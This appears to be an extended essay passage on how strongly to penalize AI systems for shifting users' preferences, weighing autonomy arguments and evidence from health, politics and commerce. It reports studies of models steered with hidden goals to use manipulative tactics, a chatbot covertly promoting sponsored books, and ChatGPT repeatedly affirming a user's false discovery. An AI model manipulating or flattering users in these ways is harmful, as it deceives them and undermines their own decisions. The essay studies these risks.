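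The case for starting with a strict penalty is that a developer can loosen it later but may not be able to undo what a lenient system has already done to its users. Starting strict keeps options open for Bob but not for the smoker, who is a year older and sicker by the time the developer loosens it.

A strict penalty also makes it harder to learn whether the penalty should be relaxed. Toxicologists can study a chemical in animals and cell cultures while the strict limit protects the public, but much of the evidence about influence comes from watching a system influence people, which a strict penalty prevents. In the thousand-influence example, a designer with k = 9 should relax the strict penalty to the middle one because only 2.6% of the extra influences are manipulative, below the 10% threshold. But a developer running only the strict system sees none of those influences, so it could run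 the system for ten years without learning whether the share is above or below the threshold.

Under the strict penalty, the developer sees that only about 0.4% of the influences that get through are manipulative. This could mean that the penalty is working or that there was little manipulation to begin with, so whether the developer keeps the penalty will depend more on how cautious or optimistic they already are than on the figure.

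Fudenberg and Liang mention the same tension as a question for later research, since relying on an AI early reveals whether it is aligned but risks early harm. A developer can address this tension by deliberately relaxing the penalty for a few people. It could train a second system at the middle setting, recruit consenting adults, and randomly assign them to one system or the other. Suppose reviewers then examined 100 of the influences that only the lighter penalty allows and found three manipulative ones. If the true share were 10% or more, they would find three or fewer less than 1% of the time. Getting this evidence would have exposed participants to three manipulations, but they knew they were in a trial and the developer could warn them afterwards.

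The developer would learn far more from such a trial than from another year of strictness, even though reviewers will mislabel some cases, volunteers may be less vulnerable than other users, and a pupil's love of mathematics takes longer than a few weeks to appear.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall holds that a good precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. By that standard, a strict penalty is a reasonable place to start only if it comes with a trial. The trial also needs a deadline because, as Sunstein notes, waiting for information has downsides, which are hard to quantify without that information.

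Requiring developers to show that a lighter penalty is safe gives them a reason to collect the evidence, but only where they gain from the result, so they will mostly run the trials that benefit them. A company that sells products has a strong reason to test whether its shopping assistant could be more persuasive, but much less reason to pay for a trial of whether its health assistant could talk more people out of smoking.

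## What respect for users' autonomy implies

The case for caution depends on how much harm manipulation might do, but many people would object to manipulation even if it did no other harm, because it takes a decision away from the person who ought to make it. This objection appeals to autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life, and seems to support a strong penalty. Autonomy also counts against a strong penalty, because a developer who trains a system never to change anyone's mind takes a decision away from its users too.

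### Two arguments from the same value

Susser and colleagues make the argument for strictness. On their account, an autonomous person can think through a choice and act on the result, and would endorse their reasons if they reflected on them, though they needn't do so every time. Manipulation can damage both, by steering people toward ends they haven't chosen and by getting them to act for reasons they don't recognize.

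Manipulation does this damage even when the result is good. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. The person would be happy, but perhaps also confused and suspicious about what had changed them. If that is right, a developer can't excuse manipulation by pointing to satisfied users or better blood tests.

The argument against strictness goes back to John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason to compel him. Applied to AI, the argument is that adults are entitled to decide what to think about and whom to listen to, and that a large part of this is hearing things that may change their minds. A developer who filters out such things for users' own good makes that decision for them without asking.

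But Mill was writing about the law and the pressure of public opinion, and a company that makes its chatbot bland doesn't compel anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will do them good. Users usually haven't consented to a strong penalty, since few know it exists. The developer's motive may also be paternalistic, unless its main concern is avoiding lawsuits.

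Whether it interferes with anyone is less clear. The entry counts withholding information as interference when a person has a right to that information. A health assistant that never mentions a smoker's cigarettes comes close to that, while a shopping assistant that never suggests a new style of coat does not. The charge of paternalism grows stronger as people rely on one assistant for more of what they read and ask.

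The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's view into what he called soft paternalism, which allows interference only when someone may not be acting voluntarily or may not know the facts. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage and let him cross if he does, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

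An assistant can practice soft paternalism by telling a user that the investment she keeps asking about is unregulated, checking that she has understood, and then helping her. A fixed training penalty is in practice closer to hard paternalism, because it keeps discouraging an influence after the user has shown that she understands and wants it.

Some philosophers would accept interfering with a person's voluntary choices for their own good. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues that Feinberg made the best available case against hard paternalism and that it fails. But even a hard paternalist has to show that an interference benefits the person, and a penalty on how far an AI shifts a user's preferences blocks good changes along with bad ones.

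### Where the arguments conflict

Both arguments rest on the idea that adults should make up their own minds, so they agree more than they first appear to. Mill also allowed compulsion to prevent harm to others, and the victim of covert manipulation hasn't agreed to the harm. Stopping a company from manipulating its users is therefore more like stopping a factory from polluting the air than like banning cigarettes, which smokers buy knowing the risk. A follower of Mill could support heavy penalties on manipulation, and Susser and colleagues consider open persuasion almost always acceptable.

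Respecting users' autonomy means both preventing manipulation and allowing legitimate change. Much of the conflict between these aims comes from penalizing how far preferences move from a baseline. That penalty applies to manipulation and legitimate influence alike, so raising it to prevent more of the first also blocks more of the second. If a system could reliably recognize manipulation, its developer could penalize that heavily and leave all other influence free, which would satisfy both aims.

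The arguments still conflict when someone chooses to have their own reasoning bypassed. A man who is afraid of flying might ask an assistant to get him onto the plane by whatever trick works, and not to tell him what it was. Susser and colleagues would still see some harm, because he wouldn't understand his own behavior. A follower of Mill would say it is his choice. The arguments can also conflict when a person wants different things at different times, as Alice does.

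### Alice changes her mind

Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to ask whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her current autonomy.

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is a classic study of people who bind themselves in advance. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. If Alice's request works the same way, the assistant should refuse the order, because she foresaw this moment and said what to do about it. An assistant that gives in whenever she asks can't help her keep to her earlier decision.

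The comparison with Ulysses has limits. He needed the ropes only until his ship had passed the Sirens, whereas Alice put no end date on her instruction. Mill argued against letting people contract themselves into slavery because they would be using their freedom to give it up, and an unlimited promise to ignore one's future self has a milder form of the same problem. Alice may also have learned something since she gave the instruction, such as a new diagnosis.

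Letting the present Alice decide avoids that problem and treats her as an adult. But it gives no weight to her earlier decision, which was also hers and which she may have thought about more carefully. It also rewards an assistant that has worn down her resolve.

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested another way of deciding. He distinguished ordinary desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order volitions, such as wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, she acts on her desires whatever she does, yet her will isn't free. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe Frankfurt's wanton, who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one leads to action.

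On this view, the assistant should find out which desire Alice wants to act on. The answer depends on why she is asking:

| Why Alice asks for fast food | Her earlier self decides | Her present self decides | Her higher-order desires decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a craving that she wishes she didn't have | Refuse | Order | Refuse |
| Her doctor has said that she no longer needs the diet | Refuse | Order | Order |
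| The assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health | Refuse | Order | Order |

The assistant should probably refuse when Alice disowns the craving and order the food when she no longer needs the diet. It shouldn't take her request at face value when its own soothing produced it. None of the three rules gives all of these answers. Frankfurt's rule works well until the assistant has changed her higher-order desires too. The rule depends on whether her desires fit together, not on how she came to have them, and they fit together once the assistant has soothed her into eating fast food without guilt.

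An influence penalty doesn't help much here. If the assistant keeps its promise, Alice may lose her taste for fast food within a few months, which is a large change from what would happen without an assistant. If it soothes her instead, she loses her wish to eat well. A strong penalty discourages both, and may discourage the promised help more, since her worries might have faded without the assistant anyway.

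The assistant could avoid some of the difficulty by asking Alice at the start how long the rule should last, what would cancel it, and whether she wants a waiting period before any change takes effect. Carroll and colleagues note that in 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described an alternative to binding oneself, which is to make only plans that one will follow. For Alice, that might mean allowing fast food on Fridays. As long as she can order the food herself, a mistaken refusal also does her little harm, and the assistant has far less power over her than the crew had over Ulysses.

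### Asking for influence

Alice asked for help acting on a preference she already had. Other people ask an assistant to change their preferences, or to try. A gambler may want to lose the urge to bet, and a voter may want to hear the best case against her own view. Refusing these requests is hard to defend on grounds of autonomy, because the user chose to pursue the change. According to the encyclopedia entry on paternalism, any sensible view must distinguish good done to people at their request from good forced on them.

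The gambler has asked for a result without saying how to reach it, so he hasn't obviously agreed to be frightened or deceived. The voter has agreed to hear one side but not to change her mind, and she may well come away with the same opinion. Her agreement makes it acceptable to select evidence in a way that would be manipulative if a news feed did it without telling her, but it doesn't extend to false statistics.

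Under a strong penalty, the gambler gets vague encouragement and the voter gets a weak version of the opposing case. The voter's loss may be harder to notice, because she might conclude that her opponents have no good arguments when in fact the developer trained the assistant not to make them.

A developer could exempt requested changes from the penalty. If the gambler asks to lose his urge to bet, the penalty wouldn't apply to changes in that urge, but it would still apply as usual to changes in how he feels about his brother. Carroll and colleagues suggest a related extension to their model. In the current model, each of a person's possible selves scores what the system does but can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. Adding such scores would let the gambler give a high score to losing the urge and a low score to being frightened out of it.

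An exemption also rewards the system for getting users to request its influence. For example, a companion app that profits from dependence could lead lonely users to ask for more. Consent should therefore count only if the system didn't manipulate people into giving it. Clicking "agree" on a page of terms also isn't a request like the gambler's.

### Consenting to become someone else

Consent isn't necessary for legitimate change, since the pupil who came to love mathematics never asked to. It isn't always sufficient either. *Autonomy and online manipulation* describes an imaginary app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from social expectations by reminding them of their goals and prompting them to reconsider their reasons for them. Cordula uses it avidly, drops several old friends whose company now seems conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. She hadn't expected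 to change so much, but she is content with the change.

According to the article, Cordula is autonomous and yet seems manipulated. If the app did only what the description mentions, it is hard to agree that this is manipulation, because the app worked by getting her to reflect. A better explanation of the unease is that she agreed to question her habits but may not have agreed to question her friendships.

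Carroll and colleagues discuss an alternative from the philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. The influence on Bob would pass this test, since he is delighted to be a conspiracy theorist. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that a manipulative nudge can make people approve of it, and suggests requiring their approval both before and after. This would rule out the influence on Bob, but it would also rule out persuading a smoker to quit if they would rather not discuss smoking, even if they would later be grateful.

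Approval beforehand raises a problem that Paul explores in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful, but you can't know what it would be like for you, and their enthusiasm may result from the change. She thinks having a child is similar.

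If Paul is right, nobody can give fully informed consent to the result of a transformative change, because people learn some of what they need to know only by changing. She suggests that they can still choose rationally by deciding whether they want to discover who they would become. Someone starting a long course of therapy with a chatbot could make that choice, but the chatbot would have to tell them what methods it will use, roughly which parts of their life may change, who profits, and how to stop.

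The right to stop using a chatbot protects users less than it seems to, because they decide whether to stop after it has changed their preferences. They may be free to leave at any time but never want to. A user could therefore arrange a check in advance, such as a month without the chatbot or a conversation with a friend who knew them before they started using it. The check should not let the user's earlier preferences automatically overrule their current ones, or it would prevent the growth they signed up for.

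Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a more gradual kind of change. An aspirant wants to acquire a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp, like a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. The student's reasons are poor at first, because she can't yet hear what is good about the music, but they improve as she works. On Callard's account, the new value is partly the student's own achievement.

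This makes the consent problem easier, because the student can renew her consent every few weeks, each time understanding better what she is agreeing to. It also suggests asking how much of the work an AI tutor leaves to the learner. A tutor that plays two recordings and asks her what differs leaves the judgment to her. One that sends flattering messages whenever she opens the app may also get her to listen more, but she contributes much less to the change.

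Renewed consent can still fail to protect a user. Bob might have become a conspiracy theorist through 20 small steps, approving each one with preferences that the previous step had altered. So the AI's methods matter even when the user has agreed to every step.

### What people say they want

Most users never tell an assistant whether they want it to influence them, so designers need some idea of what users would say if asked. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, taken from a dataset released in 2024. The survey asked people to describe in two to five sentences how an AI model should and shouldn't behave, and the answers averaged 40 words. A researcher coded each answer for the values it mentioned and whether the writer wanted them.

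In one study, 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Of the 282 people who raised the subject, 265 were against it, 12 were in favor and five were mixed or unclear. No other value drew as much opposition.

The respondents gave two main reasons. Some wanted to make their own decisions and asked the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others objected to bias, which they variously described as Western, left-wing or right-wing. They suspected designers, companies, governments and religious bodies of introducing it.

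The 18% figure might have been much higher if the survey had asked about influence directly. Most of the other 82% didn't mention influence, which doesn't mean they welcome it. However, the researchers counted objections to biased AI in the same category, so some of the 18% may not object to honest persuasion. The coding also involved judgment, and a second person who independently coded a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first.

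The survey doesn't support a strong penalty on distance in particular. People who want to decide for themselves may want to hear more arguments, and 10% of respondents asked for multiple viewpoints or a range of sources. Some wanted the truth even if it hurts. A system that avoids changing anyone's mind would disappoint these people as much as one that pushes an opinion.

### A cost or a limit

Philosophers disagree about whether a large enough benefit can outweigh a loss of autonomy. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, draws a similar distinction between the objection that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run and the objection that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. Susser and colleagues think the harm of manipulation can be outweighed, for example when nothing else will save someone whose life is in immediate danger, but they think such cases are rare.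 Kantian views often treat respect for a person's rational agency as a limit, and forbid lying and force even for the person's own good.

If autonomy is a cost, it belongs in the cost ratio. Let w be the harm that a missed manipulation does to someone's welfare and a the harm it does to their autonomy. Let b be the welfare lost when the penalty blocks a legitimate change and p the autonomy lost. Then

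k = (w + a) / (b + p)

Suppose w is 6 and b is 1. If we ignore autonomy, k is 6, and the lenient penalty was best at that value in the thousand-influence example. If we count only the autonomy lost to manipulation, with a = 3, k rises to 9 and the middle penalty is best. But if each blocked change also reduces autonomy by p = 0.5, k falls back to 6. In general, counting both losses of autonomy raises k only if a/p is greater than w/b.

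That condition probably holds for most systems, because deceiving someone violates their autonomy much more than failing to tell them something they could easily read elsewhere. The condition is less likely to hold for an assistant that supplies nearly everything a person reads, because the blocked arguments may never reach them. For most products, counting violations of autonomy as a harm means a higher k and a stronger penalty, which will also block more legitimate change.

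If autonomy is a limit, one might try to make k infinite. The threshold for blocking an influence, 1/(1 + k), would then be zero, and the system would have to block anything with the slightest chance of being manipulative. In the thousand-influence example, this would prevent all 950 legitimate changes. An equally absolute rule against keeping legitimate influences from adults would require the system to block nothing. The system can't follow both of these absolute rules about outcomes when nobody is certain which influences are manipulative.

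Absolute rules about methods don't have this problem. A system can avoid making false statements, threatening people, hiding who pays for its advice and exploiting distress all at once, if necessary by saying nothing. The developer would then train it to deliver as much value as it can without using these methods, and would not penalize it for how far users' preferences move. Such rules would allow a good lesson that changes a pupil enormously and forbid even flattery that barely affects anyone.

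The developer still has to detect the forbidden methods, and the wording of a message may not reveal them. Susser and colleagues compare two uses of an advertisement for a doctor. Showing the doctor's contact details to visitors to a health website is harmless. But they regard the ad as manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the system shows it only to people it suspects of having depression, at the times of day when those people feel worst. An auditor would have to know how the system chose its audience and timing. No training method guarantees perfect obedience, so even with an absolute rule, the developer has to test the system and decide how many violations are too many to release it.

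A limit on the methods a system may use to influence people fits both autonomy arguments better than a higher k does. It forbids the methods that Susser and colleagues object to, and it leaves adults free to hear things that may change their minds. But a system may find a manipulative method that the limit doesn't cover.

### Children and people in crisis

*On Liberty* restricts its defense of freedom to adults with ordinary understanding. For children, Mill reversed the burden of proof, so that anyone who objects to a paternalistic act has to explain why. That removes most of the objection to filtering what an AI system tells a child.

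A strong penalty on how far an AI shifts preferences doesn't necessarily suit children, because their preferences are supposed to change. Nobody would want a tutor to keep an eight-year-old's tastes unchanged. Parents and teachers can consent to much of this change on a child's behalf, but the adult the child will become also has an interest in it. Feinberg called this the child's right to an open future. That right counts against influences that close off later choices, such as dependence on a companion app, and in favor of many that widen them, such as learning to read music.

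The rules about which methods an AI may use to influence preferences should be stricter for a young child than for an adult, but the limit on how far the child's preferences may move can be loose. Teenagers are a harder case because a 16-year-old who asks for the best arguments against her parents' religion can follow them and has some claim to hear them, though her parents may disagree.

People in crisis are adults, but their present wishes may not reflect what they want at other times. The encyclopedia entry describes an argument that everyone, knowing they are subject to depression, would agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide. The purpose would be to find out whether depression is affecting the person's judgment and to try to treat it. Soft paternalism also allows such interventions.

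As in therapy, an inaction baseline works against the user here, because it would penalize the assistant for changing a suicidal person's wish to die. The assistant should be free to try to change that wish by taking the person seriously and urging them to contact a crisis line or someone they trust. One survey respondent asked for almost exactly this.

Susser and colleagues' exception allows an assistant to manipulate someone in distress only if nothing else will save them, and an assistant can rarely know that. If it lies, the person may also stop trusting it when they most need someone to talk to. People in crisis are easy to exploit, so the ban on exploiting distress matters most for them.

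The permission also has to end when the crisis ends, and the assistant may be wrong that there is a crisis. Another respondent objected strongly to warnings and refusals, saying that a frank book about suicide had reduced their suicidal thoughts. Someone who knows they are prone to crises could tell the assistant in advance what helps and whom to call. This instruction deserves more weight than Alice's ban on unhealthy food because it applies only for a short time, when the person expects to judge badly.

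## Why the balance differs in health, politics and commerce

How much an AI system changes people's minds depends heavily on the subject. The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind's manipulation study, in which Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. Every experiment used the same model, Gemini 3 Pro.

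### The same model on three subjects

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group then read cards that favored one side. The other two groups talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. Under explicit steering, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under non-explicit steering, it was not instructed to use such tactics and was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. Because the control group's cards were also one-sided, the results show what talking to the model adds to the effect of reading one-sided material.

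In the policy experiments, people discussed proposals such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one gentler. The table shows what share of the people who initially opposed the promoted side switched to it.

| | Read cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
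|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Relative to the cards, explicit steering multiplied the odds of switching by 3.4 in finance, 2.1 in public policy and 1.4 in health. For people who already leaned towards the model's view, the model multiplied the odds of holding that view more strongly by almost five in finance. In health, explicit steering did not change those odds relative to the cards, and non-explicit steering lowered them.

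People's later behavior also varied by domain. Talking to the model made them more willing to sign a petition about the policy and to stake a small real bonus on their investment plan. In health, 11% gave up bonus money for a trial of the supplement after explicit steering, compared with 10% after reading the cards.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary, reports that the model was least effective on health. This is true of its advantage over the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. Explicit steering switched a larger share of people in health than in public policy. Participants also found the health conversations repetitive and unhelpful, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be a side effect of the model's safety training. A choice between two made-up sleep tablets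 is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot they trust to help with their depression.

Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably produce more change. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their usual sources were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

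The counts are also rough. A second language model made them, only for the policy conversations, and it matched human raters 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. Simulated users drew out far more tactics (in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering) than real people did, so a developer who tests only on simulated users may greatly overestimate the base rate.

### Why one penalty doesn't fit

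Suppose a developer tunes the penalty strength λ on conversations about supplements, where the model hardly outperforms a leaflet and a light penalty looks safe. The developer then releases the model as a financial adviser, and the same hidden goal nearly doubles the share of people who switch. Results from one country may also not carry over to another, even within one subject. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

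The cost ratio k varies too. Take the thousand-influence example again, with its lenient, middle and strict penalties, and imagine three uses of an assistant in which k is 3, 15 and 60. The best choices are lenient, middle and strict respectively, for a total harm of 854. A developer who must use one setting everywhere does best with the middle one, and the total rises to 1,065, about a quarter more. (This assumes that a blocked legitimate change does equal harm in all three uses.)

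That assumption is usually false, which limits k as a guide. The ratio may be close to 1 whether both errors can ruin lives or both are trivial. It shows which error to guard against more, but not how serious the errors are.

Five features of a domain affect the balance. Severity, reversibility and effects on third parties can each increase the harm from missed manipulation or from blocked legitimate change, so they raise k only when they increase the first harm more than the second. The level of agreement on what counts as improvement determines how confidently anyone can estimate k. A conflict of interest mostly raises the base rate of manipulation, because a system that earns money from a particular choice is more likely to manipulate people into it. A higher base rate calls for a stricter penalty even if k stays the same.

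### Health: two severe errors

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell more than twice as much with the chatbot as on the waiting list. A waiting list is easy to outperform, and staff checked the chatbot's messages, which a commercial service might not do. Still, a penalty that made Therabot bland could have kept many of these people from recovering.

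Missing manipulation can be as serious an error as blocking legitimate change. In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and the chatbot kept assuring him that it was. He began to recover after putting the same question to a rival chatbot. His case shows how far a chatbot's agreement alone can lead someone into a false belief, but not how often this happens or what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

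These errors are hard to compare because one is rare and dramatic, while the other is common and easy to overlook. Suppose that, among 10,000 users of a therapy chatbot, a stricter penalty would keep two from being drawn into a delusion but would prevent an improvement in the depression of 500 others. The stricter penalty would be worthwhile only if one delusion were at least as bad as 250 lost improvements. That ratio seems much too high for a delusion that lasts three weeks. It might not be too high for one that ends in suicide, but untreated depression can end in suicide too.

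A distance penalty can again favor the wrong response here. The penalty is small when a chatbot agrees with a man who believes his neighbors are spying on him, and much larger when the chatbot gets him to see a doctor. In Brooks's case, the penalty could have worked if the developer had measured the change over weeks instead of message by message, because he moved a long way from where he started.

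People agree fairly well on what counts as improvement in health. Almost everyone would call it progress if a depressed man got out of bed or a smoker quit. This agreement makes the harm of blocking a change easier to see, and it usually lowers k. People agree less on whether a heavy but healthy person should diet, or whether a dying patient should try another round of chemotherapy. In such cases the assistant should present the options more evenly, because nobody can say in advance which change would be beneficial.

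Missed manipulation and blocked legitimate change can both harm third parties. Manipulating a parent out of vaccinating a child endangers other children, and so does preventing an assistant from answering the parent's doubts. The conflict of interest depends on who pays for the assistant, since a clinic gains when patients recover and leave, while a company that sells monthly subscriptions gains when they keep subscribing.

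So k is probably moderate or low for most health advice. Brooks's story suggests that it is much higher for an assistant that talks for hours to isolated people.

### Politics: small effects on many people

AI systems are now better at written political persuasion than the best humans researchers have been able to recruit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human,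 depending on the group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing their partner's false claims.

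This makes the influence hard to classify. Offering claims and evidence looks like rational persuasion, but few people can weigh 37 claims in 15 minutes, and people who can't tell which claims are true aren't really weighing them. The same conversation with only accurate claims would be easier to defend, though the number of claims would still be a problem.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

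Everyday use seems to produce less influence still. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two were unmodified, but users of the third ended with one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

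The comparison doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may have been rare for many people, while everyone in the third group had a whole conversation about it. The experiment does show that a hidden political agenda might achieve very little per person in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no sign in elections of the persuasive power that studies report.

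One point can still matter when a system has many users. If ten million voters in a country use the same assistant, one point amounts to 100,000 people. In the experiment, some of those shifts would have canceled out, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. But an assistant that always favored one party would push everyone in the same direction.

### A good argument, delivered ten million times

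An honest assistant's combined effect on voters may be worrying even if it gives each of them an accurate, well-chosen argument for a policy and each conversation, taken alone, is legitimate persuasion. A result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 helps explain why. Suppose 1,001 voters are choosing between two policies, one of which is better, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking it. The majority will almost certainly be right, because individual mistakes cancel out. If all of them instead follow one AI adviser that is right 90% of the time, every voter is better informed, but the majority is wrong one time in ten.

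Real voters were never independent, since they share newspapers, parties and families. An AI adviser may also replace a worse influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues rightly say that its effect depends on what it displaces. But no newspaper can talk privately with each of its readers and answer their objections. If one system did this for most of a country, a single flaw in its training or a decision by its owner could decide an election. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even with equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it could still choose which positions it argues for.

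An influence penalty that adds up how far each user moves can't detect an overall shift toward one party. It gives the same penalty for moving ten million people one point toward a party as for moving five million toward it and five million away. A developer could also measure the net shift across all users, but that wouldn't prove bias, because an honest assistant will move people toward the side the evidence favors. A better check is to ask the assistant for the best case on each side and have people from both sides judge whether it made theirs fairly.

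Rules about how an AI may persuade people can also help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which argued either for it or against it. The model could raise or lower belief, and people trusted the version that argued for the conspiracy more than the version that argued against it. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less able to promote the theory. That instruction restricts one kind of influence much more than the other, which raising λ can't do. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief, but a correction that comes after someone has voted can't change that vote.

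In politics, some of the five features lower k and others raise it. Most shifts are small and fade, which lowers k. But election results last for years and bind people who never used the system, which raises k, especially just before a vote. A user's consent to hearing one side of an argument doesn't cover everyone else who will live under the government she helps elect.

The biggest difference between politics and health is that a change from left to right, or the reverse, can't be counted as a recovery. Legitimate political change is valuable mostly because of how people reach it, so people who fear manipulation and people who fear censorship will choose very different values of k. A developer who blocks arguments to be safe is also taking a side, because leaving everyone's opinions as they are favors whoever is ahead.

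When a voter asks for the strongest case against her own view, k is low and the assistant should give it to her. But k is high when an assistant raises politics unprompted and argues the same way with everyone, and little is lost by stopping it.

### Commerce: how long the shine lasts

A platform that knows its customers well can use that knowledge to find them better products or to sell them worse ones. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, show when each is likely. In their model, every product is either good or bad, and a user learns which by buying it. Bad products eventually disappoint the user, but some are "glossy", meaning that something attractive about them hides their faults until the gloss wears off.

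Suppose that out of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are bad but glossy, and 25 are bad but not glossy. A user who can't tell them apart has an even chance of getting a good one. A platform that has observed similar customers can identify the glossy products, and two thirds of the remaining 75 are good. It can use this information to steer the user away from the glossy products, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the helpfulness effect, or toward them, which they call the manipulation effect.

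The platform's behavior depends on how long the gloss lasts. If gloss wears off at rate ρ and the faults of a plainly bad product then come to light at rate γ, a regular user takes 1/ρ + 1/γ on average to discover them. Suppose faults take a week to show once the gloss has gone. If the gloss lasts two days, the user finds out after nine days, and the platform gains little by deceiving them. If it lasts six months, the user keeps buying a bad product for about 27 weeks and grows more confident in it during that time.

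Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's knowledge makes users better off when gloss fades fast enough and worse off when it lasts long enough. The platform's profits rise in both cases. When gloss is long-lasting, a wider choice of products makes users even worse off, because the platform is more likely to have something glossy to offer. Given the proportions above, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten.

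The model depends on users not realizing what the platform knows. If they did, they would distrust every recommendation and the manipulation would stop working. People don't seem to be that wary, at least when a chatbot makes the recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of more than 5,000. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among readers who used a search page with sponsored books near the top, 22% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. The share was 61% among readers who used a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books.

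The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books suited the readers no better than the others did, and the helpfulness effect can't explain the increase. Fewer than a quarter of these readers noticed any bias. As a group, they were about as willing to keep the book instead of taking a dollar as readers who had used the search page, so measuring their satisfaction wouldn't have revealed the steering either.

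Trials in live shops provide evidence that AI increases sales, but less evidence of how. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials on a large online retail platform, where adding AI to various parts of the business raised sales by 0 to 16%. Better matching of products to shoppers and better manipulation would both produce such a result.

Labels are the usual remedy, and Salvi and colleagues tested one. They warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored". The share of readers choosing a sponsored book fell only to 55%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested political persuasion and found that a label likewise did little, but that a different form of disclosure weakened the chatbot's effect on all 60 issues. Readers may need to know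 what the chatbot is trying to do to them, which a product label doesn't disclose.

The transcripts suggest a better safeguard, which is for an auditor to measure how the assistant describes products. The chatbot praised the sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of a sale were its caveats about the other books and its flat descriptions of them. If a company assigns sponsorship at random for a test period, any consistent difference in how the assistant describes sponsored and unsponsored products must come from the sponsorship. This test detects a manipulative method directly, without a forecast of anyone's preferences.

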